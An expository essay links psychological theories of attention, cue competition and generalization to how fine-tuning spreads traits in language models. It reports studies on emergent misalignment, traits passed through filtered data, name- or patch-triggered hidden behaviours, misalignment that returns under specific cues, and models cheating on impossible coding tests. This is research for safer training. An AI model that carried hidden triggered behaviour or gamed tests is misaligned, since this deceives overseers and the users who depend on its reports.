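The classic evidence that people shift their attention comes from an experiment published in 1961 by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins. They used eight stimuli made from three features with two values each, such as black or white, square or triangle, and large or small. *A boundedly rational model for category learning* explains that only six of the 70 ways to divide these stimuli into two groups of four are structurally different. The rest repeat one of those six with the features swapped.

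In Type I, one feature determines the category, so all the black shapes might go in category A. Type II depends on two features, so category A might contain the black squares and the white triangles, whatever their size. In Types III, IV and V, one strategy works for three of the four members of each category, and the remaining member needs a different one. Type IV, for example, can consist of the large black square and the three stimuli that differ from it in a single feature. Type VI has no useful pattern, so people more or less have to memorize each stimulus.

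People made the fewest mistakes on Type I, more on Type II, still more on Types III to V, which were about equally difficult, and the most on Type VI. Later researchers have replicated this order, according to *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning*.

The position of Type II is the revealing part. Similarity alone would make it harder than Types III to V, because its members don't look much alike. A black square and a white triangle share neither colour nor shape, yet they belong together. The generalized context model can show the effect with some invented numbers. Suppose that a learner has stored all eight stimuli and that, with attention spread equally, each feature on which two stimuli differ multiplies their similarity by 0.3. The model then gives these average rates of correct answers:

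| Type | Equal attention to all three features | Attention only to the features needed |
|---|---|---|
| I | 77% | 97% |
| II | 64% | 76% |
| IV | 72% | 72% |
| VI | 58% | 58% |

When the learner attends equally to all three features, Type IV is easier than Type II. When it ignores size in Type II and divides its attention between colour and shape, Type II becomes easier than Type IV, as it is for people. Ignoring a feature doesn't help with Types IV and VI because they need all three.

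Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins concluded that people must be learning where to direct their attention, and Kruschke showed that ALCOVE reproduces the order of difficulty. When researchers later collected more detailed learning curves for the six types, ALCOVE fitted them better overall than three other models. The newer model in *REFRESH* also reproduces the advantage of Type II, but uses a set of similarity measures that are each especially sensitive to differences on one or two dimensions. The Type II advantage is therefore strong evidence that people can ignore irrelevant dimensions, but weaker evidence that they do so by adjusting weights exactly as ALCOVE does.

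### One set of weights or several

ALCOVE gives each dimension one attention strength, which it uses for every category. In *Why Shared Attention Vectors Fail*, Dome (2026) argues that this arrangement fails when a learner has to predict several outcomes at once. A network with shared attention adds up the corrections from all the outcomes before it changes a weight. Suppose that a feature is useful for one outcome, which would raise its weight by 3, but useless for four others, each of which would lower it by 1. The total correction is −1, so the weight falls even though the feature is useful for the first outcome. If opposite corrections were equal in size, they would cancel and the weight would not change.

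Dome simulated three small learning problems with four features and between three and five outcomes. When the outcomes shared one set of attention weights, the weights fell to zero for every feature, including the informative ones. The network kept useful weights when each outcome had its own set. The study includes no human or animal data, and its proof applies to models that meet several conditions, such as a rule that resets negative attention to zero. The generalized context model could still be useful for describing a single choice between two categories.

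Human eye movements suggest that one set of weights is too few. *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback* (Dolguikh, Tracey and Blair, 2021) analysed six eye-tracking datasets and found that people looked selectively at relevant features even while studying feedback on their answers. In one dataset, 204 students sorted invented microorganisms with three features, and the value of one feature determined which of the other two mattered. Most students looked at different features for different categories, which a single fixed set of weights can't describe.

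Fine-tuning often targets several traits at once. The topic of a conversation might strongly affect whether a model recommends seeing a professional but barely affect whether it admits a mistake. Estimating separate weights for each trait is therefore safer than assuming that one set covers them all.

### Task and topic in language models

The closest existing evidence for language models comes from *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), a study of emergent misalignment that varied task and topic separately. It combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticizing a text and summarizing one) to make 12 kinds of prompt. Each kind had 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts, written with the help of a language model. In the harmful version of medical advice, a user who feels well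 asks about stopping an antidepressant, and the answer encourages them to simply stop. A harmful financial summary leaves out a passage's warnings about holding too much of one company's stock.

The team fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one of 12 kinds of prompt at a time, then tested them on all 12. Another language model scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence. A human annotator agreed with these judgements on 88% to 96% of a sample, depending on the task.

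In all three models, misalignment was usually highest when the test used the same task as the training, and it varied less with the topic. Misalignment transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both allow the model to tell the user what to do. The training task also affected overall misalignment. Averaged over all 12 kinds of test, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave misaligned answers 62.7% of the time after training on harmful tutoring, but only 24.2% after training on harmful summaries. The training topic made little difference to this average, which stayed between 45.5% and 47.9%.

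Askin and colleagues also built an artificial language to control similarity exactly. Each prompt was a sequence of hidden "ideas". The topic determined which ideas could appear and how likely each was to follow another. The task was a rule for choosing the answer from the sequence. Every task had two valid answers, such as the last idea or the first, and the researchers arbitrarily labelled one misaligned. They trained a small network from scratch, taught it to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then gave it ten training steps on the misaligned answer for one task in one topic. Misaligned answers on that task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five topics, even in one that had almost nothing in common with the training topic. On the other five tasks, the increase ranged from about zero to 78 points. The largest of these increases were on a task that, like the trained one, depended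 on how often ideas occurred.

In a second artificial world, the team varied the similarity of both topics and tasks by degrees. Transfer increased with both, but more with task similarity. However, a step on one scale isn't comparable to a step on the other, because task similarity was the overlap between the sets of ideas that the rules picked out, while topic similarity was the overlap between patterns of succession. The artificial tasks also differ in the answer they require, while the topics differ only in the material, so it is not very surprising that changing the task had more effect.

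### A rough estimate of the weights

Askin and colleagues did not fit the generalized context model to their results, but some of their figures from a related experiment with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model allow a rough attempt. They first fine-tuned a "teacher" copy of the model on one kind of harmful answer. They then trained a "student" copy to match the teacher's word probabilities on answers that had passed a filter for harmful content. The students still picked up much of the misalignment, and it spread in a similar pattern. The table gives the percentage of the students' answers that were misaligned.

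| Teacher's training | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Finance tutoring | Sports summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 74.8 | 45.2 | 25.8 |
| Medical advice | 44.2 | 87.5 | 28.0 | 4.5 |
| Finance tutoring | 53.0 | 56.8 | 61.3 | 42.0 |
| Sports summaries | 8.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 | 24.5 |

Some kinds of prompt get more misaligned answers than others, whatever the training. Medical advice has the highest or second-highest figure in every row. To correct for this, one can divide the odds in each cell by the odds for the student whose teacher trained on that kind of prompt. The similarity between medical tutoring and medical advice, where only the task changes, is then 0.42 in both directions. Between medical and finance tutoring, where only the topic changes, it is 0.52 in one direction and 0.60 in the other.

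Averaging the two directions gives weights of about 0.6 for task and 0.4 for topic, with a sensitivity of about 1.4. With city-block distance, the model predicts a similarity of 0.24 between medical advice and finance tutoring, which differ in both task and topic. The observed average is 0.21, whereas Euclidean distance would predict 0.35. The city-block result is encouraging, but it is one check on one model, and it uses two of the most closely related tasks.

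The summaries don't fit the pattern. The student whose teacher trained on finance tutoring misbehaved on 42.0% of sports summaries, compared with 24.5% for the student whose teacher trained on sports summaries. The same calculation gives a similarity of about 2.2, which is impossible because nothing can be more similar to sports summaries than sports summaries themselves. In the other direction, from sports summaries to finance tutoring, the similarity is only 0.07. Harmful summaries seem to be weak training examples as well as distant ones. A usable model would need a separate strength for each kind of example, which ALCOVE's connections provide.

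A forecast also has to account for differences between prompts. Askin and colleagues used a language model to rate, from the prompt alone, how much room each prompt left for a coherent but harmful answer. After fine-tuning, models generally gave more misaligned answers to prompts that left more room. For example, an open question about a risky investment leaves much more room than a request to summarize a passage about mathematics.

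### Good behaviour that crosses topics

The importance of task seems to depend on what the model is learning. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned models again on good answers, almost any of the 12 kinds of prompt brought misalignment close to zero, whether or not it matched the task that had caused the problem. The models had received extensive safety training before the experiment, so they may have been returning to earlier behavior rather than generalizing from the new answers. Even so, a single set of weights for task and topic would not describe both how misalignment spread and how retraining removed it.

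Researchers at OpenAI found that good behaviour can also spread widely from one topic when the training aims to add it rather than restore it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains such as health, law and engineering. They used reinforcement learning to train one model on a mixture of 5% these conversations and 95% ordinary training data, and gave a second model the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53.

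For a stricter test, the team used only health conversations for the 5%. The model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points and one significant decline. On impossible coding problems, where a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Its score on a general test of misalignment rose from 0.840 to 0.877, a gain small enough to be chance. Another model, whose added conversations excluded health and science, still improved on health evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues write in their announcement that the breadth of the health result initially surprised them.

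In the generalized context model, this looks like a low weight on topic. It may also mean a low weight on task, since avoiding tricks in code is very different from discussing someone's health. But the OpenAI team did not fit the model either, and its results aren't enough to estimate the weights. The evaluations differ from the training conversations in topic, task and scoring method all at once, and there is no measure of how large each difference is.

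The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding good behaviour. The health-only model differed from the baseline in both its conversations and its rewards, and Jagadeesh and colleagues report that models trained on a lot of health data tend to do well on alignment evaluations. A third model, trained on the same health conversations with ordinary rewards, would separate the two explanations. To estimate the weights, the team would also need tests like those of Askin and colleagues, which change the topic while keeping the task the same, and vice versa.

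## How contrasts in the training data decide which feature gets the credit

Attention weights describe what a learner relies on after training, but a developer needs to predict this from the training data, mainly by looking for contrasts between examples. A feature that appears in every example may gain little influence over the behaviour, but adding examples that show what happens without it can greatly increase its influence. Psychologists found this in rats and pigeons in the 1960s, and language models show a similar effect that is sometimes surprisingly large.

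### A tone that pigeons ignored

In 1960 H. M. Jenkins and R. H. Harrison rewarded pigeons for pecking a lit key while a 1,000-hertz tone played. For some birds, the tone played throughout training. When the experimenters later changed the pitch, these birds kept pecking at much the same rate, so their generalization gradient was almost flat. Other birds also had periods of silence, when pecking earned no food. Their gradient peaked sharply at 1,000 hertz. The two groups' training differed only in these silent periods.

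The lit key helps explain why the tone had so little effect without those periods. In a 1977 experiment summarized in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, some pigeons learned to peck with the tone playing in complete darkness. Their gradient for pitch was steeper than that of birds that could see a lit key, apparently because the light had been competing with the tone. Psychologists call this cue competition, in which features present together share or compete for the credit for an outcome.

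### Blocking and relative validity

Leon Kamin showed in the late 1960s that earlier learning can stop an animal from learning about something new, an effect called blocking. First, rats heard a sound before each electric shock. Later, the sound and a light came on together before the same shock. When the light then appeared alone, these rats hardly reacted to it. Rats that had only experienced the sound and light together reacted to the light much more. Jones and Pearce (2014), in *The fate of redundant cues*, explain that the light was redundant for the first group because the sound already predicted the shock. When Kamin made the shock stronger as he introduced the light, the rats did learn about the light.

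People show blocking too. In a common version of the experiment, participants learn which foods give an imaginary patient an allergic reaction. They first see that apples cause a reaction, then that apples eaten with a second food also do. *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* explains that they should then expect less of a reaction to the second food than to a food they saw only as part of another pair that caused a reaction. Pearce and Bouton (2001) report in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* that researchers reliably find blocking when people judge causes.

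In 1968 Allan Wagner and three colleagues showed that how much rats learn about one cue depends on the cues presented with it, even when the rats have learned nothing in advance. To demonstrate this relative-validity effect, they gave rats two combinations of cues, AX and BX. In one group, the outcome always followed AX and never followed BX. In the other, it followed each combination half the time. The outcome therefore followed X half the time in both groups, but the rats reacted to X less in the first group, where A and B were better predictors.

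A developer can't tell which feature a model will associate with a behaviour just by counting how often they occur together. A greeting might accompany cautious answers half the time in two datasets, but affect the model's caution only when it is trained on the one where nothing else predicts caution.

### The Rescorla–Wagner equation

Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, accounted for effects like these with a single equation. Each cue has an associative strength, V, which measures how strongly the learner expects the outcome when the cue appears. After each trial, the strength of cue A changes by

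ΔV_A = αβ(λ − V_T)

Here λ is the highest strength the outcome can support, or zero if the outcome does not occur. V_T is the total strength of all the cues present. The learning rates α and β lie between 0 and 1, and α depends on how noticeable the cue is, while β depends on the outcome. Earlier theories compared λ with the strength of each cue separately. Using the total makes the cues compete, because once they jointly predict the outcome, none of them gains more strength.

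Suppose a light and a tone come on together and food always follows. Let λ be 100, and let αβ be 0.4 for the light and 0.1 for the less noticeable tone. On the first trial the prediction error is 100, so the light gains 40 and the tone gains 10. Their total is now 50, which leaves an error of 50, so they gain 20 and 5 on the second trial, then 10 and 2.5 on the third. The strengths settle at 80 for the light and 20 for the tone.

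If we now mix in trials with the light alone and no food, the first lowers the light's associative strength by 0.4 × 80 = 32, to 48. When both cues next appear with food, their total is 68, so the error is 32. The light recovers to 60.8 and the tone rises to 23.2. After one more trial of each kind, the light is at 52.6 and the tone at 27.2. The changes stop only when neither kind of trial produces an error, which requires 0 for the light and 100 for the tone.

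| Training | Light | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Both together, with food | 80 | 20 |
| Light alone with food, then both together with food | 100 | 0 |
| Both together with food, mixed with light alone and no food | 0 | 100 |

In all three cases, food follows every tone, yet the tone's final strength ranges from 0 to 100. The middle row shows Kamin's blocking effect. The bottom row is a simplified version of Jenkins and Harrison's second group, with the light in place of the lit key.

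Explaining relative validity requires an extra assumption about learning rates. If the rates are all equal, X ends with a strength of about 33 in both of Wagner's groups. If trials with the outcome change the strengths twice as fast as trials without it, X stays at 33 in the first group but averages about 44 in the second, a difference in the same direction as Wagner's result.

The order of training also matters. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* works through a light-and-tone version of Kamin's experiment. When light-only trials are shuffled together with trials of both cues, the light still ends up with all the credit. If the trials with both cues come first, the tone keeps whatever strength it gained, because the equation updates only the strengths of cues that are present.

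For a network with one adjustable connection per cue, the equation is equivalent to gradient descent, the general method used in fine-tuning. This is one reason to expect similar competition between cues in language models, although they have billions of connections and are not given their cues in advance.

### Where the equation goes wrong

The equation predicts that a fully blocked cue has no strength. Jones and Pearce tested this with 24 rats and sugar water. Cue X appeared only with A, which already predicted the sugar. Cue Y appeared with B when sugar followed and with C when it did not. According to the equation, the rats should have reacted more to Y than to X. Over two tests they reacted more to X, although the difference appeared only in the first. Earlier experiments had found the same reversal in rats, pigeons and people. A feature that always accompanies a behaviour may therefore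 keep some influence even when another feature already predicts the behaviour.

A second problem is that the equation doesn't allow learning about a cue that is absent. In 1981 Kaufman and Bolles gave rats shocks after a noise and a light presented together, and then repeatedly presented the light without a shock. The rats became more afraid of the noise, though they had not heard it in the meantime. Pearce and Bouton note that other animal experiments did not find this increase. So it is unclear whether contrasting examples would have the same effect when added in a later round of training as when mixed in from the start.

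The follow-ups to Reynolds's pigeon experiment suggested that weak responding does not always mean weak learning. In *Selectivity in associative learning*, Boddez, Haesen and colleagues (2014) describe cue competition in people as the result of what they encode, what they retain and what they express when tested.

### Peak shift

A contrast can also move the peak of a generalization gradient, an effect called peak shift. In 1959 H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking a key lit at 550 nanometres. Some of the birds also saw the key lit in a nearby colour, such as 560 nanometres, and got no food for pecking it. When tested, these birds pecked most at about 540 nanometres, a colour that had never brought food but was further from the unrewarded colour than 550 was.

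Kenneth Spence's classic explanation is that the birds learn a tendency to peck around the rewarded colour and a tendency to hold back around the unrewarded one, and that their behaviour reflects the difference. Suppose both tendencies follow bell-shaped curves with a standard deviation of 15 nanometres. The pecking curve peaks at 550 nanometres with a height of 100, and the holding-back curve peaks at 560 with a height of 50. Subtracting the second curve from the first gives 60 at 540 nanometres, 64 at 545, 60 at 550 and 30 at 560. The peak has moved about 5 nanometres away from the unrewarded colour.

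This result depends on the curves having rounded tops. If both tendencies fell exponentially at the same rate, as Shepard's law suggests, the peak would stay at 550. Shepard expected rounded curves mainly for stimuli that the learner easily confuses. On this account, peak shift in a language model would be most likely when the model barely distinguishes the contrasting situations.

No published study seems to have tested for peak shift in a fine-tuned language model. A test would need a dimension, such as the length of the user's message, with many ordered steps and no natural reason for the behaviour to increase in either direction. A developer could teach one copy of a model to end its answers with a summary when the message is about 50 words long. A second copy would get the same examples, plus 60-word messages answered without a summary. If peak shift occurs, the second copy should add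 summaries most often to messages shorter than 50 words.

### The same examples with and without contrasts

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a set of examples can have almost no visible effect by itself but a strong one after researchers add examples that do not show the trait. This is the closest parallel in language models to Jenkins and Harrison's result.

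In their main experiment, the team instructed a copy of the Qwen3-8B model, the teacher, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A filter kept only plain lists of whole numbers, so the data contained no German words. The team then fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same model, on 5,000 of these lists. A student sometimes picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data if both start from the same model, an effect called subliminal learning. This student apparently learned nothing, since it never answered ordinary questions in German, even when they mentioned Michael.

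Next, the team added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The new student answered 72.0% of questions from Michael in German and none of the questions from anyone else. Extra training time doesn't explain the change, because students that trained on the 5,000 lists for as many steps still never used German. Using 100,000 lists from the German-speaking teacher, with no contrasting lists, didn't help much either, as German answers never rose above 4.0%.

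Two other experiments show that the effect does not depend on hidden signals from a teacher. In one, the students learned to name birds. Michael's examples used obsolete names from an 1838 book, while the contrasting examples used names from the same book that are still current. With the contrasts, the student answered unrelated questions from Michael like someone from the nineteenth century. The other experiment used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The team put a white patch on images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them all as 7, and then tested whether the patch would also make the network mistake 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a 7.

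| What the examples taught | Marking feature | Contrasting examples added | Trait without contrasts | Trait with contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 100,000 number lists | 0% | 72.0% |
| A nineteenth-century manner | The name Michael | 20,000 current bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reading a digit as 7 | A white patch | 9,000 unpatched digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

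The percentages are from tests in which the marking feature was present. When it was absent, the network almost never mistook a digit for a 7. The bird figures are less exact than the others because a language model judged whether answers sounded nineteenth-century, and the team found its judgments lenient. The team also found the same pattern when the trait was misalignment.

The contrasts had to resemble the marked examples. When the team replaced all the contrasting number lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared. In the digit experiment, adding 9,000 more correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the error rate to 6.2%. The marking feature was also essential, since removing the names from every example reduced German answers to 0% in all nine versions the team tried.

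Clarke and colleagues compare their contrasting examples to Rescorla and Wagner's account of what happens when one of two paired cues appears without the outcome. In the German experiment, the number task and the name Michael always occurred together. Credit for the German went mostly to the task. This had no visible effect because the test questions didn't involve number lists. The contrasting examples contained the task without the German, so the credit moved to the name.

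Measurements inside the students support this explanation. The team measured how far each student's activations had moved in the direction that the German instruction moves the original model's activations. In a student trained only on Michael's lists, the activations had moved a little for every user, about 100 units for Michael and 51 for others. In the student trained with contrasts, they had moved 600 units for Michael, while the movement for other users was almost at right angles to the German direction.

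### Why the credit moves

The team also offers a simple statistical model. It assumes that training divides the trait between two features, the task and the name. Let T be the share that goes to the task and N the share that goes to the name. There are n_p marked examples, which contain both features and show the trait, and n_c contrasting examples, which contain the task but neither the name nor the trait. Training then finds the values of T and N that minimize

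n_p(1 − T − N)² + q n_c T² + aT² + cN²

The first term is the error on the marked examples. The second is the error on the contrasting ones, where q measures how closely their task matches that of the marked examples, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms are penalties for moving away from the original model. The penalty a is much smaller than c because the model represents the task far more strongly than a name, so a smaller adjustment has the same effect.

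At the minimum, a small change in T or N makes no difference, which gives

n_p(1 − T − N) = (a + q n_c)T = cN

The task's share is therefore T = cN/(a + q n_c), and the part of the trait that the student fails to learn is cN/n_p. These two and N must add up to 1. Solving for N gives the formula in the paper, where N is called L:

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

L is the share of the trait that will appear in an ordinary conversation when the name is present. L stays low if there are too few marked examples, which makes c/n_p large, or too few close contrasts, which makes the last term large.

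Without contrasts, a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 marked examples give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03, and the task's share of the trait is 0.96. Adding 100,000 contrasting examples with q = 1 reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015, which raises L to about 0.76 and lowers the task's share to 0.01. Any number of unrelated examples, with q = 0, would leave L at 0.03. The team chose these constants for illustration, and L is not a percentage of answers, so the closeness of 0.76 to the observed 72.0% means little.

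The formula also predicts that, for a fixed total number of examples, the effect is greatest at some mixture of marked and unmarked ones. With 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were marked and fell to 0% when all or none were. A second set of runs had a lower peak at a slightly different mixture, so the peak's exact position is uncertain.

Some results don't fit the formula, under which marked examples alone can never raise L above a/(a + c), or about 0.03 here. When the team trained Google's Gemma-3-4b-it on marked examples alone, it learned to answer Michael in German if there were enough of them. Its highest rate of doing so averaged 26% with 50,000 examples and 100% with 200,000. Qwen also learned to do this from 30,000 marked examples alone if the team added Michael's name after the teacher had written the lists.

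The formula also leaves out how training proceeds. Developers usually update a model on small batches of examples, and the effect tended to disappear when batches averaged fewer than about one marked example. Adding more contrasts could then weaken the trait. In the German experiment, the effect never appeared with plain gradient descent, but it did with AdamW, a common variant that adjusts the step size for each connection. Developers can therefore reasonably use the formula to predict the direction of the effect, but not to calculate how many examples are safe.

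All the language-model results come from two small models and data built for the experiments. Even so, they show that a developer can't judge a set of examples in isolation, because its effect can depend on the rest of the training data.

### When an instruction takes the credit

In all these experiments, the feature that got the credit had no connection with the trait at first. A developer can also choose a feature that already produces the behaviour. Inoculation prompting does this by instructing the model to produce the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model produces it less when the instruction is absent.

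*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. The researchers repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", before every example. When they removed the instruction, the model almost never spoke Spanish but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

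This closely resembles blocking. The model already responds to the instruction by speaking Spanish, so the Spanish answers cause little prediction error and leave little for other features to explain. The capitals are still unexpected, so training teaches the model to use them in general. Tan and colleagues similarly explain that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole.

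If that is right, an instruction should work only when the model already associates it with the behaviour. The team found this for emergent misalignment from insecure code. Instructions that described malice or flawed code reduced the misalignment. A meaningless string did not, and neither did a prompt that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention the flaw.

Another of their experiments comes even closer to Kamin's two stages. They first taught a Qwen model to write in capitals when it was called Alice in its instructions and in Spanish when it was called Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations then worked as inoculation, although they had not worked before this training.

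O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, built such an association on a larger scale. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems misbehave when an invented tag is present and behave normally otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the tag in every example. When they tested it without the tag, 21% of its in-domain answers were misaligned, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same tag but not trained on the documents. Out-of-domain, the average rates were 17% and 41%, respectively.

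The results are more encouraging for the blocking account than for the method. Ordinary inoculation prompts worked at least as well, and the benefit did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Even without the tag, prompts similar to those in the fine-tuning data could bring back some of the misalignment.

### Behaviour that returns with its context

Moving credit to an instruction or another context does not remove the behaviour, which may come back when that instruction or context does. This is the usual form of conditional misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found it after three treatments that seemed to have worked.

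One treatment was to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the prompt asked for the answer in a template that looked like code, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% and 31.2% of the time, respectively.

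The ordinary conversations appear to have acted as contrasts and tied the bad behaviour to code. Insecure code alone makes these models misbehave in many settings, so the contrasts restricted a trait that the models would have learned anyway. Clarke's contrasting examples in the German experiment instead revealed a trait that had appeared to be absent.

The feature that gets the credit can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a harmful ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After training on this data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip. When the remark was about a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

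A second treatment was to train GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on good conversations. After 10,000 conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. The code template raised the rate to 0.41%, which is small but about ten times the rate without it.

Similarly, a rat that learns to fear a sound in one place and loses the fear in another usually regains some of it when returned to the first place. Pearce and Bouton explain that places do not act quite like lights and tones in such experiments, because a place may affect how an animal reacts to the sound even when the animal shows no fear of the place itself. For a language model, this means that a harmless answer to a contextual cue on its own is weak evidence that the cue is harmless. The cue also needs testing together with a range of questions.

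Inoculation prompts, the third treatment, can also become cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so and to answer everything else truthfully and helpfully. When they then asked questions unrelated to trivia with the instruction present, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Obedience can't explain these answers, since the instruction asked for good behaviour outside trivia.

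Looser forms of permission had a weaker effect. When the training requests said the insecure code was for teaching, GPT-4.1 seemed well behaved on standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question had a similar educational framing. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

### Which prompts bring the behaviour back

A developer can't test every prompt, and the wording of the dangerous ones is not always obvious. In some of Dubiński's experiments, even instructions that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt brought the behaviour back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict which prompts would do this.

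Researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on five kinds of bad advice with an inoculation prompt. With no instructions, the smaller model's answers were misaligned only 1.2% of the time. The inoculation prompt raised this to 48.1%, although some of that increase may just be obedience, since the prompt asked for malice. They then tried many other instructions and compared two ways of predicting their effects. One used a standard text-comparison model to measure how similar an instruction's wording was to the inoculation prompt. The other compared the fine-tuned model's activations just before it began to answer with its average activations on the training examples.

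| Behaviour and model | Correlation with similar activations | Correlation with similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

These are rank correlations with how often the behaviour returned. The last two rows come from a harmless version in which the inoculation prompt was an instruction to use capital letters. Wording may have been a poor predictor there because some test prompts were instructions not to use capitals, which share many words with the inoculation prompt but mean the opposite.

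Activations predicted better than wording, as Liu and colleagues also found for values, where comparing written descriptions was almost useless. Kwon and colleagues' correlations are much higher than Liu's 0.45, but their task was easier because they measured activations after fine-tuning and ranked prompts for a behaviour they already knew about. They also chose the network layer that predicted best, and made no similar adjustment to the wording measure. The results cover two behaviours in one family of models. They do not show that similar activations cause the behaviour to return, but a correlation is enough for choosing which prompts to test first.

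### Reading a dataset for contrasts

Before fine-tuning, a developer can run the following checks on the training data. They use the earlier example of a model that learns to admit uncertainty when answering medical questions.

1. List the features that occur in every example of the trait. These might include the medical topic, the question-and-answer task, the length of the answers, a fixed system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) and the model or person that wrote the answers.
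2. For each pair of these features, look for an example that has one without the other. If every medical question comes with the same system prompt, the data can't show which of them should get the credit. Medical questions without the prompt would separate them.
3. Check what the model should do in the separating examples. Legal questions with uncertain answers would encourage the habit to spread beyond medicine, while legal questions with confident answers would tie it to medicine. Medical questions that have well-established answers, stated plainly, would tie it to real uncertainty.
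4. See how closely the separating examples match the others. A legal question in the same format is a much better contrast than a request for a poem.
5. Run the original model with each instruction that appears in the data. If an instruction already makes it admit uncertainty, the instruction may take most of the credit, and the habit may fade without it.
6. Repeat the checks on the complete training mixture whenever its contents change, including data that has nothing to do with the trait. Any feature that separates the examples with the trait from the rest, even a user's name, belongs in the tests, both present and absent.

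## What the number and variety of examples imply

Contrasting examples show a learner directly where a behaviour stops. Many fine-tuning datasets contain only examples of the trait, but the number and variety of those examples still give evidence of how widely it applies. If a thousand cautious answers all concern medicine, a person would start to suspect that the caution applies only to medicine, because a general rule should have produced some examples about other topics. Psychologists have expressed this inference as a formula. People follow it loosely, and there are good reasons to doubt that fine-tuned models follow it at all.

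### The size principle

In 2001, Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended Shepard's theory of the poisonous berry, which dealt with a single example, to any number of examples. In their account, a learner considers many hypotheses, each a set of cases that the concept might cover. Wu and colleagues call this Bayesian concept learning and describe it as a hybrid of rules and similarity. Each hypothesis has a sharp boundary, like a rule, but averaging over many of them produces the smooth gradients that similarity would give.

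The learner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, P(h), and updates it with Bayes' rule after seeing the examples X:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) / sum of P(X | h′) × P(h′) over all hypotheses h′

Here P(X | h) is the probability of seeing these examples if h is true. If h covers |h| cases and each of the n examples is a random draw from them, then

P(X | h) = (1/|h|)^n if h covers all the examples, and 0 if it misses any

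A wider hypothesis spreads its probability over more cases, so it gives each one less. This favors narrower hypotheses that fit the examples, a preference called the size principle, which strengthens with every example. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, illustrates it with a friend who picks one of several dice, with between 6 and 10 sides, and rolls it 12 times. Every roll comes up below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but they are about 460 times as probable with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

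Suppose the model that learns to admit uncertainty sees three examples, all medical. A narrow hypothesis covers 20 kinds of medical question, and a wide one covers those plus 20 kinds of legal question. The probability of the three examples is (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000, under the narrow hypothesis and (1/40)³, or 1 in 64,000, under the wide one. With equal priors, the odds are 8 to 1 for the narrow hypothesis, so the learner gives only an 11% chance that the habit extends to law.

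A strong prior can reverse this. If the learner began with odds of 20 to 1 for the wide hypothesis, three medical examples reduce them to 2.5 to 1, which still favours it. Each further medical example halves the odds again. The table gives the probability that the habit extends to law.

| Medical examples seen | Equal priors | Prior odds of 20 to 1 for the wide hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 91% |
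| 3 | 11% | 71% |
| 5 | 3% | 38% |
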